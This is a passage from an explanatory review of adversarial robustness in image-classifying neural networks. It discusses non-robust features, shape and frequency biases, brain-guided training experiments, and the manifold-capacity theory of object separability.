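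Over 90% of the successful attacks at 8/255 also affected the copies, which suggests that bugs aren't the main reason for the collapse, even though filtering the images doesn't remove them. When Crawford and colleagues used the new network as a filter, the resulting images looked like those from a standard network. The new network had gone back to non-robust features, even though the images it was trained on were supposed to lack them. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset doesn't by itself determine which features a network learns, because features also depend on how the network processes its input.

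Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and put the weakness in the network's internal arrangement. A layer can represent more features than it has units if it gives them directions that are not quite perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is small on ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can nudge many at the same time. If $\delta_i$ is the nudge to feature $i$ and $\epsilon_i$ is its overlap with a target feature, the target changes by

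$$\sum_{i} \delta_i\, \epsilon_i$$

If fifty features each overlap with the target by 0.1, nudging each of them by 0.1 changes the target by 0.5, although each contributes only 0.01. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from the relabelled images because the perturbations combine useful features in this way. If so, the data need not contain a separate class of brittle patterns.

They tested the idea in toy networks that represent 100 features with only 20 units. More superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. Nobody can measure superposition directly in real networks, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's responses from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust ResNet-18s. That fits the hypothesis, but robust networks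 may also have simpler responses for other reasons, such as discarding fine detail. If Gorton and Lewis are right, fragility depends on how a network arranges its features as well as on which ones it uses, which brings the feature-based account closer to the geometric one.

Non-robust features can also hurt a network when nobody is attacking it. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 unaltered images of the ImageNet validation set. Across three network designs, the mildly robust network was right and the standard one wrong on 4.3% to 5.0% of the images. The reverse was about twice as common, which fits the view that non-robust features help on balance. When Zhang and colleagues removed fine detail from the images that only the robust ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the standard ResNet-50 got 31.8% of them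 right. Some improvement was to be expected, because the standard network had got all of these images wrong and its score could only rise.

When they transplanted the fine detail onto other images, those images took on the original wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so the detail wasn't misleading by itself. Cropping 2% from the edges corrected about a third of the misclassified images but caused about as many new errors. These results make it hard to think of a non-robust feature as a fixed pattern that one could find and erase, because its effect depends on the rest of the image.

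### Real patterns or artefacts?

A pattern that predicts labels in new photographs is not random noise, but it may be an artefact rather than a property of the objects. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) proposes this third category for patterns that arise from the interaction between the world and the instrument that records or processes it. A lens flare, for example, reveals where the light sources in a scene are, although the flare itself is not part of the scene. The Gibbs phenomenon is closer to what a network does. When engineers approximate a signal with a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots wherever the signal jumps. The overshoot reliably marks the place of the jump but does not match the signal's height there.

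Buckner, a philosopher, argues that such features may still be useful to science. Birds with a fourth type of colour receptor can see contrasts in plumage that people can't, and a network might likewise detect something real that is invisible to people. This matters in fields such as protein folding, where networks made better predictions than models that scientists could understand. Buckner suggests three ways to tell whether a feature is of this kind: work out which design choices produce which features, check whether different methods find the same feature, and test whether intervening on the feature changes anything else in the world.

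Li, Wang and colleagues had in effect run the second check in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by the 2019 procedure and trained networks on them with four methods. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three learn from images without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches. They then trained a linear classifier on what each of these three had learned. Networks trained on the robust version kept at least 79% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on the original images. With the non-robust version, the worst method kept only 31%.

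Non-robust features carry over between network designs trained with labels, but much less well to other ways of learning, so they pass one version of Buckner's test and do poorly on another. Li and colleagues call them shortcuts specific to one learning method. This weaker transfer to other methods makes them look more like artefacts than properties of cats and deer, though a real feature could also be hard to learn without labels.

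### From non-robust features to a robust one

All of this evidence concerns the claim that fragile networks use non-robust features. Researchers often confuse this with the claim that some identifiable feature makes whatever relies on it robust. The 2019 experiments don't support the second claim. Ilyas and colleagues define a robust feature by its resistance to perturbations, so saying that a robust network relies on robust features is close to saying that it is robust. Their filter also takes its features from a network that adversarial training has already made robust, without identifying what those features are. To explain robustness, researchers have to name a feature they can measure separately from it, and then show that relying on that feature makes a network harder to attack.

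Outside the study of spatial frequencies, shape has been the most popular candidate. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published tests using images whose shape and texture conflict, like those Shao and colleagues later showed to their guided networks. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) recount in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* that people choose the shape in about 96% of the cases where they name either cue, while most ImageNet networks strongly favour texture. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on ImageNet pictures repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. These networks relied more on shape and coped better with some kinds of image damage. Perhaps networks are fragile because they rely on texture where people rely on shape.

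In *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Borji (2020) applied the idea to attacks by giving a network a map of each image's edges alongside its colours, because small perturbations hardly move an object's edges. Borji reported better robustness to several attacks, including PGD. But the defence also used adversarial training, so the result suggests that edges can help a network already learning to resist attacks. It does not show whether relying on shape protects a network on its own.

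Other evidence suggests that robustness leads to a preference for shape, rather than the reverse. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that adversarial training makes networks prefer shape, although the training isn't designed to do so. One reason is that the training produces smoother filters, which block pixel-level noise. Such filters would also blur fine texture, so the preference for shape could be a by-product. The results from Shao and colleagues also support this, since the networks they smoothed with weight decay became more robust but shifted much less toward shape than the brain-guided networks did.

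Researchers have also increased networks' shape bias directly, though mostly to test robustness to ordinary image damage. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021), training on edge maps increased shape bias without consistently improving robustness. Training on pictures repainted in varied styles increased both, but the variety of styles may have improved robustness, with shape bias as a side effect. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with more shape bias usually handled changes of style better and noise worse. This suggests that shape bias is not protective in general.

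Gavrikov and Keuper did include attacks. They compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, measuring shape bias and performance on several benchmarks and under PGD attacks. Earlier comparisons had often mixed network designs or looked only at adversarially trained networks. With the design fixed, many of the correlations they reported disappeared, and adversarially trained networks often followed different trends from the rest. No single bias, including shape, accounted for how well the networks generalised overall. These correlational results can't exclude a modest effect of shape, but a feature that made any network robust should have correlated more clearly with robustness.

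Even the premise that standard networks prefer texture is in doubt. A test that pits two cues against each other shows which one a network favours, but the network may still depend heavily on the other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time and measured how much the performance of people and networks dropped. Standard convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of contour, rather than texture. Since these networks are also very easy to attack, reliance on shape in general cannot explain the robustness of human vision. A defender of the hypothesis would have to narrow it to global shape, the arrangement of the whole outline.

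## Do the spatial frequencies people rely on explain robustness?

Global shape is hard to define and even harder to measure in a photograph. Spatial frequency is easier to work with because researchers can split any image into coarse and fine detail. They can then damage one, keep the other, and test whether a network trained on the resulting images is more robust.

### Measuring coarse and fine detail

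Any image is a sum of gratings, which are striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls like a wave. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. A calculation called the Fourier transform finds the amplitude of each grating (the strength of its contrast) and its phase (where its stripes fall). If a grating has $u$ cycles across the image and $v$ cycles down it, its frequency is

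$$f = \sqrt{u^2 + v^2}$$

An image 224 pixels wide can hold at most 112 cycles from side to side, because each cycle needs at least two pixels. Researchers usually divide frequencies into octaves, where the top frequency is twice the bottom one. One octave runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image, and the next from 56 to 112.

Low frequencies carry the broad layout of a picture, such as the overall shape of an elephant against the sky, while high frequencies carry details such as fur, grain and sharp edges. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so a perturbation that is small compared with the coarse differences between photographs may be as large as the differences in fine detail. This is a reason to expect networks that rely on fine detail to be easier to attack.

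### The case for low frequencies

In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) proposed that brain data make networks robust partly by making them rely more on low frequencies. They studied one network guided by mouse V1, using the 2019 method, and another trained to predict responses in monkey V1. For each image, they searched for the smallest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that produced a chosen wrong answer. Its size averaged 1.34/255 for an ordinary network and 3.09/255 for the mouse-guided one. The perturbations for the mouse-guided network were also coarser, with half of their power below 0.32 cycles per pixel, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network.

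They also made hybrid images, which combine the coarse part of one photograph with the fine part of another from a different category. As they raised the frequency dividing the two parts, the networks switched from the fine image's label to the coarse image's. The ordinary network switched at 53% of the maximum frequency and the mouse-guided network at 37%, so the mouse-guided network needed less of the coarse image to recognise it.

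The monkey data fit the hypothesis less well. Monkey guidance raised the average smallest perturbation from 1.93/255 to 2.64/255, but the half-power frequency fell only slightly, from 0.316 to 0.306 cycles per pixel. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. They estimate that, at the image sizes used in the recordings, mouse V1 neurons prefer about 2.7 cycles per image and monkey V1 neurons about 16.3. If human vision is more like a monkey's than a mouse's, low frequencies probably explain less of human robustness than the mouse results suggest.

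Li and colleagues also made an ordinary network harder to attack by putting a fixed blur in front of it. The blur erases the fine part of a perturbation before the rest of the network receives it. The result therefore shows that sensitivity to fine detail is one weakness that attacks exploit, but not that learning to use coarse detail makes a network robust.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, instead changed the training images, training eight network designs on mixtures of sharp and blurred pictures. Standard training photographs are usually sharp, but much of what people see is blurred because peripheral vision has low resolution and the eyes take time to refocus. Networks trained with strong blur became tuned to lower spatial frequencies, classified by shape more often and were more robust to noise. They also predicted responses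 in early visual areas better than networks trained on sharp images did, but were no better for monkey V4 or IT.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, approached the question from the other side, by asking how robust networks resemble V1. They began with a theory about how a population's responses vary. If researchers rank the independent directions of variation from largest to smallest, the variance along the $n$th direction in mouse and macaque V1 falls off roughly as

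$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

with $\alpha$ close to 1. When $\alpha$ is below 1, too much of the response encodes fine detail, and the theory predicts that tiny changes to an image can change the response drastically. Adversarially trained networks had a higher $\alpha$ than ordinary networks of the same design, but it was still well below 1. Across 40 networks, $\alpha$ correlated only weakly with accuracy under attack (0.36), and the correlation depended on the method of analysis.

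The link with frequency was somewhat stronger. Kong and colleagues showed the networks small patches of grating and recorded which frequency each unit preferred. Networks whose preferences were more like those of macaque V1 were generally more robust, with a correlation of 0.54. The robust networks had more units that preferred about 3 cycles per degree of visual angle. At the image size Kong and colleagues assumed, that is about 19 cycles per image, a middle frequency rather than a low one. However, 14 of the 40 networks had been trained to be robust, and this training may have produced the V1-like preferences as a side effect.

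### The human channel

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people need to recognise objects. They turned ImageNet photographs into faint grey images and added noise confined to one octave at a time. Fourteen people sorted the results into 16 categories, with no time limit. For each octave, the researchers found how much noise brought accuracy down to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the thresholds:

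$$S(x) = A\, e^{-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}, \qquad f_{\text{centre}} = 1.75 \times 2^{\mu}$$

Here $x$ counts octaves upwards from 1.75 cycles per image, $A$ is the height of the curve, and $\sigma$ sets its width. For the averaged human data, $\mu$ was 4.5, which puts the centre at 39.6 cycles per image, and the curve was one octave wide at half its height. Fitting each person separately gave an average width of 1.4 octaves. This human channel is roughly the band that people use to recognise letters, which is surprising given how much more varied photographs are.

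The 76 networks in the study had spatial-frequency channels between 2.3 and 6 octaves wide, so noise that hardly affected people could disrupt the networks. Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust.

Their own data give this idea mixed support. Among networks without adversarial training, those with narrower channels did better under a PGD attack at 4/255. But adversarial training made the channel wider and less like the human one. The adversarially trained networks with the widest channels were the most robust under the study's main attack, which had an unusually large budget of about 25/255. At 4/255, channel width and robustness were not significantly related among adversarially trained networks. Shao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that concentrating on the human channel correlates with robustness, but that holds at best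 for networks without adversarial training. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested frequency preferences and channel measurements, which predicted overall generalisation no better than shape bias did.

### Where attacks put their power

In their 2026 experiments, Shao and colleagues tested both candidate bands on the networks they had guided with human brain data. They first measured which frequencies the networks were most sensitive to. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so most of the change should fall in the frequencies where a small change does the most damage. They made perturbations with PGD at 4/255, kept the ones that succeeded, and used the Fourier transform to find how much of the perturbations' power fell in each frequency band.

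For every network, power was lowest at the coarsest frequencies and rose towards the finest. Guidance shifted this profile only slightly, but the shifts followed a clear order. Shao and colleagues compared the change in each band with the gain in robustness, both relative to the unguided network, across seven guided networks and three controls. Four bands stood out:

| Frequencies (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness gain |
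|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (the human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The networks that gained most from guidance were therefore those for which attacks had shifted power from the finest detail to the human channel and the lowest frequencies. The profiles were similar at budgets of 3/255 and 5/255, with an $\ell_2$ limit, and with the simpler FGSM attack.

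The correlation of 0.98 is high, but it comes from only ten networks and reflects only their rank order, not the size of the changes. The bands are also not independent. Each figure is a share of total power, so a rise in one band requires a fall in others. The correlation for 7 to 14 cycles is the least secure, with a p-value of 0.033 that would not be significant after a standard correction for testing six bands.

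The direction of causation is also unclear. If guidance makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, attackers have to shift their perturbations to other frequency bands, and power in those bands will rise even if the network uses them no more than before. Testing whether a band protects a network requires changing the network's reliance on it directly, as Shao and colleagues did.

### Forcing a network towards one band

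They did this by phase scrambling, which leaves the amplitude of every grating alone but moves its stripes to random positions. Edges and outlines depend on many gratings lining up, so scrambling destroys the recognisable structure in a band without changing the band's overall contrast. A mask $M$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original phase $\phi$ survives at each frequency:

$$\phi' = \angle\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\, e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

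Here $\phi_r$ is a random phase, and $\angle$ denotes the phase of the mixture. The grating stays in place where $M = 1$ and has a random position where $M = 0$.

Shao and colleagues mixed these images into the training data of new ResNet-18 networks, using the same 50 categories as for the guided networks. In most conditions, they replaced 30% of the training images to create a weak bias and 50% to create a strong one. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested it on unscrambled photographs attacked with PGD.

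One condition preserved the human channel and scrambled the rest. Three others preserved low frequencies in different ways:

- "Extreme" preserved only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image.
- "Fixed blur" preserved what survives a blur of 1.5 pixels, the setting Li and colleagues had used.
- "Mixed blur" used the range of blurs from Jang and Tong, and its strong version scrambled 80% of the training images.

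The two blur conditions preserve part of the human channel. If that channel were the source of robustness, both should have produced more robustness than the extreme condition, and the human-channel condition should have produced the most.

Networks biased towards the human channel were clearly less robust than ordinary ones, and a stronger bias reduced robustness further. The low-frequency conditions left robustness unchanged or raised it slightly. The gains were small enough that the paper's methods section describes all the biased networks as comparable to or worse than the baseline.

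The printed formula for the human-channel mask centres it at 4.5 on a scale of $\log_2 f$, which is about 23 cycles per image and lies below the human channel. But Subramanian and colleagues give their value of 4.5 in octaves above 1.75 cycles per image, which puts the centre at 39.6 cycles per image, near the middle of the channel. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because Shao and colleagues report that the trained networks became more sensitive in the intended band. If the experiment did use the lower centre, it mostly tested the wrong frequencies.

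The guided networks had shifted towards both bands, so each band may help only in combination with the other. To test this, Shao and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of scrambled images, each preserving either the human channel or the lowest frequencies. These networks came closest to the guided networks' frequency profile, reproducing much of the shift, but they were again less robust than the baseline. This result is the best evidence in the study against a frequency explanation.

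The researchers then reversed the masks, scrambling one band and leaving the others intact. Scrambling the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced it more. The human channel therefore isn't uniquely necessary, although the networks could have compensated by relying more on other bands.

This last result also makes the earlier ones harder to interpret. Scrambling the lowest frequencies is harmful by itself, and the human-channel condition scrambles them, so the damage may come from losing those frequencies rather than from relying on the human channel. The same applies to half of the scrambled images in the combined condition. Pushing a network towards the human channel in this way didn't protect it in these experiments, but the channel itself may not be harmful.

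### How much do low frequencies contribute?

Low frequencies could still explain the benefit of guidance if a small shift towards them were enough. Shao and colleagues compared guided and frequency-biased networks directly. The guided networks had started from pretrained weights, unlike the frequency-biased ones, so the researchers trained new low-frequency networks with a matching procedure.

The new extreme network shifted towards low frequencies about twice as much as the guided networks, but was no more robust than any of them. The mixed-blur network shifted up to four times as much and was about as robust as the network guided by LO, a later visual region, even though the LO-guided network had barely shifted. Shao and colleagues conclude that low frequencies contribute to robustness but cannot account for the full benefit of guidance.

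The comparison is less one-sided than their description of "modest" gains suggests. LO guidance protects a network better than guidance from V1, V2 or V4, and the mixed-blur network was as robust as the LO-guided one without using any brain data. The argument also depends on larger shifts bringing larger gains, but there may be a best amount of shift, beyond which the network loses useful detail. Li and colleagues found that both too little and too much blur reduced accuracy under ordinary image damage. Still, a best amount would not explain how the LO-guided network became robust with almost no shift.

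The fixed-blur condition was also a weaker test of the earlier work than it appears. Li and colleagues chose a blur of 1.5 pixels for CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. On those images, it halves the contrast of gratings at about 4 cycles per image. On a 224-pixel image, the same blur halves contrast at about 28 cycles per image, so it leaves much more of the object's detail intact.

How the bias is imposed also matters. When Shao and colleagues filtered out the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them, the networks' preferences shifted less cleanly and robustness did not improve. *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, also reports no gain from filtering or from adding noise to the unwanted bands. Filtering may fail because it removes a cue from some images without making it misleading,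 so the network can keep using the cue wherever it remains.

### Are the biased networks more like the brain?

Two networks could rely on the same frequency band but use different patterns within it. Shao and colleagues therefore checked whether the frequency-biased networks had become more like the brain in other respects.

They used representational similarity analysis, which compares two systems without matching individual units to neurons. For 1,000 images, they computed the distance between the responses to every pair:

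$$D_{ij} = \|h_i - h_j\|_2$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of responses to image $i$, either in the network's last 512 units or in the voxels of a brain region. The distances between images form one table for the network and one for the brain region. If two photographs evoke similar responses in the brain, they should also evoke similar responses in a brain-like network. The final score is the rank correlation between the two tables.

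The brain data came from V1, V4 and TO in one person. Most frequency-biased networks matched all three regions about as well as the unguided network did, and far less well than the guided networks, as expected, since guidance trains a network to match these regions. The strong mixed-blur network matched V1 and V4 somewhat better, which fits Jang and Tong's finding that blur mainly improves the match to early visual areas. No frequency bias clearly improved the match to TO, the region whose guidance gives the most robustness. The combined network was no closer to the brain than the baseline, despite its similar frequency profile.

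### What is left of the feature-based account

These results are strong evidence that using the human channel is not enough to make a network robust, and that low frequencies do not fully explain why neural guidance works. Low frequencies could still be a partial cause. The results also do not test features defined by anything other than frequency, such as a particular arrangement of contours, so the guided networks might be robust because they use better patterns that happen to lie in these bands.

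The experiments also change frequency preferences only through the training images, which shift the whole network in one direction. In the brain, neighbouring neurons prefer different frequencies, and the visual system's wiring may fix some of these preferences before any learning. A network with such constraints built in might behave differently. Li and colleagues' blur layer, a crude example, did improve robustness, but Shao and colleagues point out that such a layer also changes the gradients that attacks use. Building in more realistic tuning without that side effect would be a fairer test.

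Shao and colleagues see the shift in frequencies as a by-product and favour the geometric account.

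## What are object manifolds, and how is their separability measured?

The geometric account grew out of research on how the brain recognises an object that almost never produces the same image twice. *Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) treated this as a problem about the shape of object manifolds. An object's manifold is the set of responses to all views of that object. In the retina, a face's manifold lies in a space with about a million axes, one for each retinal ganglion cell, the type of nerve cell that carries signals out of the eye. Turning the face from side to side and nodding it up and down traces out a two-dimensional surface in this space, and changes in position, size and lighting add a few more dimensions. The same face has a separate manifold in V1, in IT and in each layer of a network.

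In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface with any number of dimensions. Researchers also use the word loosely for a set of scattered points, such as the responses evoked by a thousand photographs of pandas. That set is a category manifold, and it usually varies more than an object manifold because the photographs show different animals in different surroundings.

### Why manifolds start out tangled

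As an object moves, its views trace a curve in pixel space. Suppose a camera has three pixels in a row and the object is a bright dot one pixel wide. As the dot moves from left to right, the camera records (1, 0, 0), then (0, 1, 0), then (0, 0, 1). The point halfway between the first and last images is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which shows two faint dots and is not a view of the object, so the path from the first image to the last has to bend. In a real photograph, a small shift changes thousands of pixels as edges pass over them, so the surface bends in many directions.

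Curvature causes trouble when there is a second object to tell apart from the first. Take four pixels arranged in a ring. Object A lights up two neighbouring pixels, and object B lights up two opposite ones. Their views are:

| Object | All views |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| B | (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 1) |

A and B have no images in common, but a linear readout cannot separate them. Each pixel is bright in half of A's views and half of B's, so the two objects have the same average view. Any weighted sum of the pixels has the same average for A as for B, so it cannot be above a threshold for every view of A and below it for every view of B.

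DiCarlo and Cox compare such manifolds to two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The sheets don't intersect, but no flat cut can separate them. To show that this happens with realistic images, they generated 120-by-120-pixel pictures of two faces, with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting, and found that the two manifolds were badly tangled. On this view, the retina usually has all the information needed to tell the faces apart, but in a form that a weighted sum can't use. The exceptions are cases such as heavy occlusion, where two objects can produce the same image and the brain has to rely on prior assumptions.

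### How repeated stages could flatten them

DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*, suggest that each stage of the ventral stream combines two kinds of computation. One builds selectivity, the tendency to respond to particular combinations of inputs. The other builds tolerance, which preserves that selectivity when the view changes.

In the ring of pixels, we can add four units, one for each pair of neighbouring pixels, that respond only when both pixels in their pair are bright. Every view of A activates exactly one unit, and no view of B activates any. A linear readout can therefore tell A from B by summing the four responses, which gives 1 for A and 0 for B. The units' selectivity makes the two objects separable. This selectivity requires a nonlinear step, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of the pixels is still a weighted sum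 of the pixels.

A unit that outputs the largest of those four responses will respond to A in any position, which makes it tolerant to shifts. Some cells in V1 may work in a similar way. Hubel and Wiesel, who made many of the early recordings there, proposed that "complex" cells pool the responses of "simple" cells that prefer the same pattern in slightly different places.

One round of this is enough for four pixels but not for faces. A V1 neuron receives signals from only a small patch of the scene, so it can flatten only the piece of the manifold that this patch reveals. V2 can then do the same with V1's output, and so on up to IT. DiCarlo and colleagues liken this to a car assembly line, where workers each do a few simple operations and together build something complicated. Each stage puts more of the existing information about the object into a form that a weighted sum can read, without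 adding any new information.

Spreading responses over more neurons may also help, because the extra axes make it easier for a flat boundary to separate the object manifolds. DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that V1 has roughly 30 times as many output neurons as inputs. The brain also has to learn which changes to tolerate, usually without anyone naming the object. DiCarlo and Cox suggest that it uses timing. Images that arrive within a fraction of a second of each other usually show the same object, so the differences between them are probably changes of view. They support this with experiments in which altering what people saw from one moment to the next changed their object recognition in predictable ways.

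According to both papers, the actual algorithm is unknown. DiCarlo and Cox simulated an IT population in which the two face manifolds were flat and separate, but they chose suitable preferences for the 500 neurons by hand and did not know how to compute such responses from real images. The simulation illustrates the goal of untangling without showing that the brain reaches it. Recordings from monkeys provide some evidence that it does, since a weighted sum of the responses of about 200 IT neurons can identify an object's category despite changes in position and size.

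### Flattening, collapsing and disentangling

DiCarlo and Cox argue that the brain separates objects with populations of neurons that also preserve information about position, size and pose. A typical IT neuron responds to many objects, but to one most strongly. Its response weakens as that object moves away from the best position, but it still responds more to that object than to the others. Making every neuron ignore the viewpoint completely would also separate the objects, but it would collapse each manifold to a single point and lose this information.

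In the paper analogy, the brain uncrumples the sheets and stacks them with their edges aligned. One flat boundary then separates points by sheet, and another separates points on the left from points on the right, whichever sheet they are on. In the ring of pixels, the four pair units indicate both that A is present and where it is, because a different unit responds in each position, while the pooled unit indicates only that A is present.

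Untangling differs from disentangling, which in machine learning means giving each cause of variation its own axis, such as one for size and another for lighting. A representation can have either property without the other. Manifolds that have collapsed to well-placed points are perfectly untangled, but the representation has no axis for size or lighting. A disentangled representation could put the identity of three objects on one axis, at 1, 2 and 3, and then no flat boundary could separate the middle object from the other two. The aligned sheets come closer to disentangling because a linear readout can recover the pose, but pose may still be spread over many neurons.

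### Counting how many objects a flat boundary can separate

One way to measure how tangled object manifolds are is to train a linear classifier and record its accuracy, but the result also depends on the number of neurons, the number of objects and the particular task. In *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017) developed a measure that accounts for these factors and relates separability to the manifolds' size and shape.

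Suppose that $N$ neurons or units represent $P$ objects, each with its own manifold, and that each object is randomly labelled +1 or −1. The labelling is separable if some hyperplane has all the +1 manifolds on one side and all the −1 manifolds on the other. When $P$ and $N$ are large, the probability that a random labelling is separable falls sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the load, $P/N$, passes a critical value called the manifold capacity, $\alpha$. A higher capacity means that the same number of neurons can keep more objects separable.

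Because the labels are random, the test does not depend on any particular task. If almost any division of the objects into two groups is separable, a downstream neuron could in principle learn whichever division a task requires.

The simplest case is a manifold that has shrunk to a point. For $P$ points in general position (meaning that no coincidence of placement makes the problem easier or harder), a classic formula gives the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

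$$C_0(P, N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

Four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and by the formula 8 of them, or half, are separable. The fraction is always one half when $P = 2N$, so the capacity for points is 2. With 512 units, the fraction of separable labellings already drops quite suddenly, from about 99% for 950 points to 50% for 1,024 and 1% for 1,100.

At the other extreme, let each manifold grow without limit along $D$ directions, so that it fills a flat $D$-dimensional sheet. A boundary can avoid cutting through such a sheet only if it runs parallel to it. Meeting this condition for all $P$ manifolds uses up $PD$ of the $N$ dimensions, and the boundary must separate the $P$ centres with what is left. Real manifolds fall somewhere between a point and an infinite sheet, which gives

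$$\frac{1}{2} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\alpha} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2} + D$$

For 512 units and 16-dimensional manifolds, the upper limit is 1,024 objects and the lower limit is 31. Even the lower limit is notable, because each manifold contains infinitely many points. But the range is too wide to be very useful unless we know how large the manifolds are.

### Radius and dimension

The size that matters is how far a manifold extends towards the boundary. For any labelling, the best boundary rests against some of the manifolds, and Chung and colleagues call the point that represents a manifold at this contact its anchor point. The anchor point moves when the labels or the other manifolds change. Averaging over all these possibilities gives an effective radius and an effective dimension:

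$$R_M^2 = \big\langle \|\tilde{s}\|^2 \big\rangle, \qquad D_M = \big\langle (\vec{t}\cdot\hat{s})^2 \big\rangle$$

Here $\tilde{s}$ is the position of the anchor point relative to the manifold's centre, in units of the centre's distance from the origin, and $\hat{s}$ is the direction of $\tilde{s}$. The random vector $\vec{t}$ represents the influence of the other manifolds on the boundary. The angle brackets denote an average.

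The radius measures how far the anchor points typically lie from the centre, and the dimension $D_M$ measures how many directions they spread over. An anchor point of a small round ball can lie in any direction, so $D_M$ equals the number of dimensions the ball occupies. $D_M$ is much smaller for a long, thin manifold, because most of its anchor points lie near the two ends. A manifold can therefore extend slightly in hundreds of directions and still be easy to separate.

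Chung and colleagues showed that a complicated manifold with a high effective dimension (in practice, about 5 is enough) has about the same capacity as a ball with the same $R_M$ and $D_M$. This makes the problem much simpler, because they had already worked out the capacity of balls.

### A worked example

Separating balls is much like separating their centres with some room to spare. The required room is the margin $\kappa$, the least distance allowed between any point and the boundary. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner had worked out the capacity for points with a margin, which Chung and colleagues write as an integral. Evaluating the integral gives

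$$\frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)} = (1+\kappa^2)\,\Phi(\kappa) + \kappa\,\varphi(\kappa)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $\kappa$. With no margin, the right-hand side is ½ and the capacity is 2, as before.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, found how much margin a ball requires. In the theory's units, a ball of radius $R$ in $D$ dimensions extends about $R\sqrt{D}$ from its centre towards a typical boundary. If the boundary clears the centre by that much, it clears the whole ball. For small $R$ and large $D$, then,

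$$\alpha \approx \alpha_0\big(R\sqrt{D}\big)$$

The last layer in the networks that Shao and colleagues trained has 512 units. If the manifolds there have 16 dimensions and $R = 0.25$, the margin is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$. Since $\Phi(1) = 0.841$ and $\varphi(1) = 0.242$, the formula gives $1/\alpha = 2 \times 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925$, so the capacity is about 0.52 objects per unit, or 266 objects for the layer. If $R = 0.5$, the margin is 2 and the capacity falls to 0.20, or 102 objects.

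These radii are not especially small, so the approximation is slightly pessimistic. The 2017 paper improves it by dividing the margin by $\sqrt{1+R^2}$, and the 2015 paper gives a full formula for balls that needs numerical integration. All three methods give similar results:

| Method | Capacity at $R = 0.25$ | Capacity at $R = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simple approximation | 0.52 (266 objects) | 0.20 (102 objects) |
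| Approximation with corrected margin | 0.54 (275 objects) | 0.24 (122 objects) |
| Full formula for balls | 0.55 (284 objects) | 0.25 (128 objects) |

Doubling the radius cuts the number of separable objects by more than half in every row. Because the simple approximation depends only on $R\sqrt{D}$, halving the radius has the same effect as reducing the dimension to a quarter. The balance is different for large manifolds, where Chung and colleagues give

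$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + R_M^{-2}}{D_M}$$

Once the radius is well above 1, shrinking it further hardly helps until it approaches 1, whereas halving the dimension always doubles the capacity.

All these formulas assume that the manifolds' centres point in random directions, but real centres are often correlated. For example, the responses to all photographs may share a large common component, which crowds the manifolds on one side of the space. Crowding lowers capacity because a random labelling will often put close neighbours on opposite sides of the boundary.

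### Capacity in trained networks

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), Cohen, Chung and colleagues applied the theory to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, three standard ImageNet networks. To handle correlated manifold centres, they removed the components the centres shared and analysed what remained. They sampled 4,096 units from each layer and measured two kinds of manifold.

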